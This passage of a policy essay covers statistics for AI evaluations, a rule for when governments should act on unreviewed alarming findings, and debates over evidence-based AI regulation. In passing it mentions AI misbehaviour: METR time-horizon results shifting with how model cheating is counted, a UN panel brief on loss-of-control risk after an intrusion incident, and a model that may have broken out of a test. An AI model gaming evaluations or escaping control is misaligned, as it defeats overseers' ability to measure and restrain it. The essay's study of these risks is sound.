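Some differences favor AI. Most AI experiments do not need human volunteers, so Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that researchers could use much larger samples than medicine or psychology usually can. They complain that many conferences and journals give no guidance on sample size, and that some papers do not report theirs.

A mask trial would need about 146,000 people to detect a fall in infections from 2% to 1.8%. Testing whether a safeguard reduces a model's rate of harmful answers by the same amount would take about as many runs of the model. If each run cost 10 cents, the experiment would cost about $14,600, and a team with enough computing power might finish it in a day. Hong and colleagues' trial with human participants cost $1.9 million.

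AI tests can also allow cleaner comparisons than clinical trials. RECOVERY had to adjust its dexamethasone results for a chance difference in age between the groups. AI testers can run the same model on the same tasks with a safeguard on and then off, so the two groups start out identical. They can also test dangerous behavior in a simulation, whereas a doctor could never deliberately give patients a harmful treatment.

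Extra runs cannot make up for a shortage of good tasks, however. If a team gives a model *k* tasks and runs each one *m* times, the standard error of its average success rate is roughly:

√(*a*² ÷ *k* + *b*² ÷ (*k* × *m*))

Here *a* is how much the true success rate varies between tasks, and *b* is how much the result varies between runs of the same task. Running each task more times reduces only the error from *b*. METR had 14 tasks in the range that mattered most for the leading models of 2025. If *a* were 40 percentage points, the standard error would be at least 40 ÷ √14, or about 11 points, however many times each task was run. The 95% interval would extend about 21 points either side of the estimate.

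When a government receives an alarming result about an AI model, it can often ask a second team to repeat the experiment within days, whereas the RECOVERY trial of COVID-19 treatments could not have been repeated that quickly. The second team needs access to the model, however, and experiments on how people use AI take months. Building a test that is still hard enough to be informative is slower and more expensive than rerunning an old one, so governments would gain more from paying for new tests in advance than from paying for more runs of existing tests.

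## When a government should act before review

Even if a government pays for many tests in advance, its officials will sometimes face an alarming result that nobody outside the original team has checked. A simple rule can help them decide whether to act at once or wait, mainly by requiring them to state what harm a mistake would do.

### The rule and two examples

Let *p* be the chance that the finding is right, *B* the benefit of acting before review if it is right, and *H* the harm of acting before review if it is wrong. Acting now is better than waiting if:

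*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *H*

Adding *p* × *H* to both sides and dividing by *B* + *H* gives a threshold for *p*:

*p* > *H* ÷ (*B* + *H*)

*B* includes only what the government gains by acting early. If it would adopt the measure after a favorable review anyway, *B* counts only the measure's benefits during the weeks of waiting. *H* keeps growing until the government reverses the measure, and some of the harm is permanent.

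Suppose a laboratory reports that an AI coding tool used across a government department sometimes leaks passwords, and reviewing the report would take four weeks. The figures here are invented. If the report is right, the leaks cost £5 million a week more than doing without the tool would. The department could suspend the tool, which would waste £250,000 of work a week if the report is wrong. Or it could cancel the contract and buy a replacement for £60 million, which it could not recover. If the report is right, the department will have to buy the replacement anyway, so cancelling before the review would prevent only about four weeks of leaks.

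| | Suspend the tool | Cancel the contract |
|---|---|---|
| *B* | £20 million | £20 million |
| *H* | £1 million | £60 million |
| Threshold for *p* | 5% | 75% |
| Expected result if *p* is 30% | Gain of £5.3 million | Loss of £36 million |

With a 30% chance that the report is right, the department should suspend the tool but keep the contract. The same evidence justifies suspending the tool but not cancelling the contract, so whether a finding is "good enough for policy" depends on the policy.

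### When review is worth the wait

Review is worth its delay only if it could change the decision. Suppose reviewers who see only the written report endorse 90% of correct findings and 40% of wrong ones. If they reject this one, the chance that it is right falls from 30% to:

(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.6) = 0.03 ÷ 0.45, or about 7%

That is still above the 5% threshold, so the department would suspend the tool whatever the reviewers concluded. Waiting for their review could cost £20 million.

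A second team with access to the tool and the laboratory's records might endorse 95% of correct findings and only 5% of wrong ones. If that team rejected the report, *p* would fall to about 2% and the department could safely switch the tool back on. The department should run this check, but it should suspend the tool first. It should wait for the result before cancelling the contract, because the check could save it £60 million.

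### What the rule leaves out

The £1 million figure assumes that someone lifts the suspension as soon as the review fails to support it. Officials often left COVID-19 guidance in place after the evidence changed. If the department forgot about the suspension for two years, *H* would rise to £26 million and the threshold to 57%, so the suspension would no longer be justified at a *p* of 30%.

Acting early can also make the finding harder to check. Giving out hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin left fewer patients for trials of those drugs. Similarly, an order that takes an AI model offline could stop outside scientists from testing the claim behind the order, unless the government preserves their access. This matters even when the finding is right, because officials still need to know how serious the problem is and what would fix it.

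A false alarm may lead people to ignore the next warning. But people also lose trust in a government that knew of a danger and kept quiet, so officials should consider both risks when deciding whether to act before review.

The hardest problem is that experts may disagree about *p*. Past replication projects offer a rough starting point. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams describe a psychology project in which only 36% of 100 studies replicated with a significant result in the same direction. In cancer biology, a team managed to repeat 50 of 193 experiments and found effects 85% smaller on average. Both projects tested published studies in other fields, so their results are a reason to avoid overconfidence, but they can't be used to estimate *p* for AI.

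Claims about future catastrophes don't have even a rough base rate. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports a September 2026 dispute over a former Anthropic employee's claim that people who build AI think it could wipe out humanity before 2030. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, said scientists should separate what they know from what they can only "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. The rule cannot settle such a dispute because if *B* is 1,000 times *H*, the threshold is about 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 0.01% chance.

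For less extreme claims, the disagreement may not matter. An official who puts *p* at 10% and one who puts it at 60% would both suspend the coding tool but keep the contract. Governments can therefore often act despite such disagreement by looking for measures that are justified under everyone's estimate.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

Much of the argument about AI regulation is about which measures have a low enough *H*. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024) came out in September 2024, shortly before California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill called SB 1047. It argued that "highly committal policy" should require evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard", because a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks could do more harm than good. It also called for researchers to measure marginal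 risk, meaning the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines.

The rule supports them on measures that are expensive and hard to reverse. But they did not define "highly committal" or say how high the standard should be, so a politician could use the phrase against almost any bill. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, observed that year that many people calling for evidence-based policy doubted that AI posed catastrophic risks and opposed SB 1047.

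Casper and colleagues replied that demanding too much evidence before regulating can prevent governments from ever getting it, because developers hold so much of the information. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient, for example, is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition labels is process regulation. They concede that weak evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules.

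"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 process goals for AI regulation, including registration of advanced models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, none of seven jurisdictions fully required independent risk assessments, and the UK had met only one of the 15 goals, by setting up a government AI institute.

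Acting before review is the stronger position on registration and incident reports. If the risk turns out to be small, some companies will have filled in forms unnecessarily, but the government will have learned how small it is. Independent assessments cost more, especially for smaller developers. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work.

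Their use of history is less convincing. They draw on tobacco and fossil fuels, where companies exploited scientific uncertainty to delay regulation, and they quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco: "A demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". The word "always" is wrong, because RAPID C-19 was right to spend almost two years asking for better evidence on ivermectin. Tobacco and climate change are both cases where early warnings proved correct, so they cannot show how often such warnings are correct.

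Casper and colleagues also complained that five of the 17 people behind the 2024 statement, including a vice president at Meta, had industry ties that it did not disclose. The 17 later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but gave no details. Readers deserved to know about those ties, but the argument about costly laws does not depend on them.

After his veto, Newsom asked for a report on how California should govern AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) counted simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with earlier technologies as evidence, along with observed harm. They pointed out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would cause extensive damage. But physicists understand explosions far better than anyone understands future AI systems, so predicting harm from AI is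 harder than the example suggests.

Their account of the early internet is more useful. Engineers designed its protocols for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's self-copying program, the Morris worm, compromised 5% to 10% of connected machines within a day, but by then the insecure design was hard to change. Delay can therefore make a measure harder to carry out as well as postpone its benefit. The team concluded that inaction would be extremely harmful if the people who fear the most extreme risks are right, but said it did not know whether they are.

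The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations, leaving governments to weigh these risks. It says that in 2025 some companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This was sensible if the burden of the safeguards was small compared with the possible harm.

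### Where the two sides agree

Rishi Bommasani and Stephen Casper helped write the International AI Safety Report, and their positions are closer than their papers suggest. Their groups both accept that weak evidence can justify delaying the most restrictive rules, and both want developers to disclose more and governments to learn about incidents. Bommasani and colleagues even suggested a registry of capable models in the 2024 statement. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international group of AI researchers also asked policymakers to set up reporting by developers that would generate evidence.

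They still disagree about thresholds based on computing power, which some laws use to decide which models to cover. The 2024 statement found no solid evidence for the thresholds in use and called for more rigorous studies. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor measure of danger, but think it may be the only workable one until governments can test models well themselves. A rough threshold is good enough for registration, but a ban would need a better one.

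### A standing group for rapid appraisal

The closest international counterpart to RAPID C-19 is probably the UN's scientific panel on AI, which the General Assembly established in August 2025. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* describes a panel of 40 members who serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company. It also reports that the panel found most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models, so a shared appraisal could be especially useful to them.

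The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI plans to publish annual reports and short briefs on fast-moving issues. The next annual report is due to inform a meeting in May 2027. The panel released its first brief on 21 September 2026, less than four weeks after OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face intrusion. According to the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it issued the brief as an "advance unedited version" and distinguished what the incident showed from what might happen later. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable.

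Those are good habits for a rapid appraisal. Four weeks is fast for an international committee, but NHS England aimed to finish an urgent treatment policy in six days. *The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, from the UN Innovation Network, describes the panel's mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", so a government that reads a brief still has to decide what to do.

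Bommasani wrote in 2025 that the panel's exact function was unclear and that President Trump's remarks at the UN that September might threaten its role. One member, Joelle Barral, is an executive at Google DeepMind, which makes the panel's independence from companies harder to demonstrate, even if she serves in a personal capacity. The panel may also be too cautious for some decisions. Co-chair Maria Ressa said it required broad scientific consensus before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), but a well-supported minority view would be enough to justify a measure with a 5% threshold.

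UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when the panel published its preliminary report (UN News, 2026). That is good advice for incident reporting but too general for a costly ban. Governments would do better to pair the panel with small national teams that can repeat a test within days and recommend a specific response. The UK's AI Security Institute already has staff who test models, but it could easily lose access to those models.

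### Trials and thresholds prepared in advance

The RECOVERY trial started quickly because British researchers had kept a study ready for the next pandemic. AI researchers could do the same by agreeing on a protocol, obtaining ethical approval and reserving a laboratory before a worrying model appears. Hong and colleagues' biology trial shows that a randomized study of AI assistance is feasible, but it was a single project. To keep such a study ready, researchers would need to create new tasks regularly, and developers would have to agree in advance to provide their models.

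Governments can also decide beforehand which results would trigger which responses. In a 2024 statement, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a blueprint that would match particular capabilities or harms to possible policies. People who disagree about when a danger will arrive could still agree on what to do if it does. Casper and colleagues called the statement's milestones, including the blueprint, "unworkably vague". The criticism is fair because the statement gave no examples of a trigger and its response.

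Companies have gone further than governments here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. These typically set out what a company will do if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Bommasani and colleagues describe one case in the California report. In February 2025, Anthropic warned that its next model might need stronger safeguards against weapons misuse, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The warning gave the company time to prepare. But most of these commitments are voluntary, and a company that sets its own threshold also judges whether its model has crossed it.

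An international version remains a proposal. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that Guterres noted a call in September 2026 to explore creating an institution that could convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds.

Officials who set a threshold for acting before review need to settle the scoring method along with the number, and say who may change either one. If a government had agreed to act when a model's time horizon passed 24 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol could have fallen on either side of the threshold. METR's results put its time horizon at 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted cheating.

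### Confidence levels and expiry dates

A stated confidence level helps most when it comes with a probability. NERVTAG's "moderate" confidence, for example, meant 50% to 75%. In the coding example, moderate confidence would be enough for the department to suspend the tool but not to cancel the contract. If the department were told only that there was "concerning evidence", it couldn't determine whether either step was justified.

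The UN panel's mandate includes recording disagreement as well as consensus, which is part of what an official needs. Numbers can make a guess look more scientific than it is, so an appraisal should also give the range of experts' estimates. It should state exactly what they are estimating, because experts may be 90% sure that a model broke out of a test but see only a 5% chance that it would do so in ordinary use.

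An expiry date limits *H*. If the department's suspension ended automatically after eight weeks, it could waste at most £2 million and the threshold would be 9%, compared with 57% if nobody lifted it for two years. The UK's Tier 4 restrictions had a review date, and emergency use authorizations are temporary. In AI policy, Bommasani and colleagues recommended in 2025 that governments be able to update or replace regulatory thresholds as technology changes, but this is weaker than making a measure expire automatically.

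The main objection to expiry dates is that a company could wait for a rule to lapse, or withhold the data that would justify renewing it. A government could prevent this by extending the measure automatically if the company refuses to cooperate. Expiry dates suit bans and suspensions better than reporting rules, because a government needs continued reports to see whether incidents are becoming more common.

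### Stricter reproducibility rules

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want to improve the evidence before it reaches officials. They found that annual publications in information and computer science grew by 72% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 26% in biomedical and clinical research. More papers leave less time to check each one, though their quality is not necessarily worse. The two researchers want AI conferences to require preregistration of research plans, and suggest that public computing centers could help teams run larger experiments.

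In 2025, they reported that AI research venues did not require preregistration. NeurIPS had hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but these attracted few papers compared with the main conference. The pair acknowledge that preregistration can lengthen projects. The delay matters less for a trial prepared in advance than for an urgent investigation. In an urgent investigation, a team could instead post a one-page plan before looking at the results.

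Conference rules would also not apply to system cards or incident reports. For those, a government could ask for a simpler check, such as having one outside person open the data and repeat the main calculation. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams give an example of what this can catch. Governments used a 2010 economics paper on public debt to support spending cuts, and researchers who later tried to replicate it found missing data and calculation errors.
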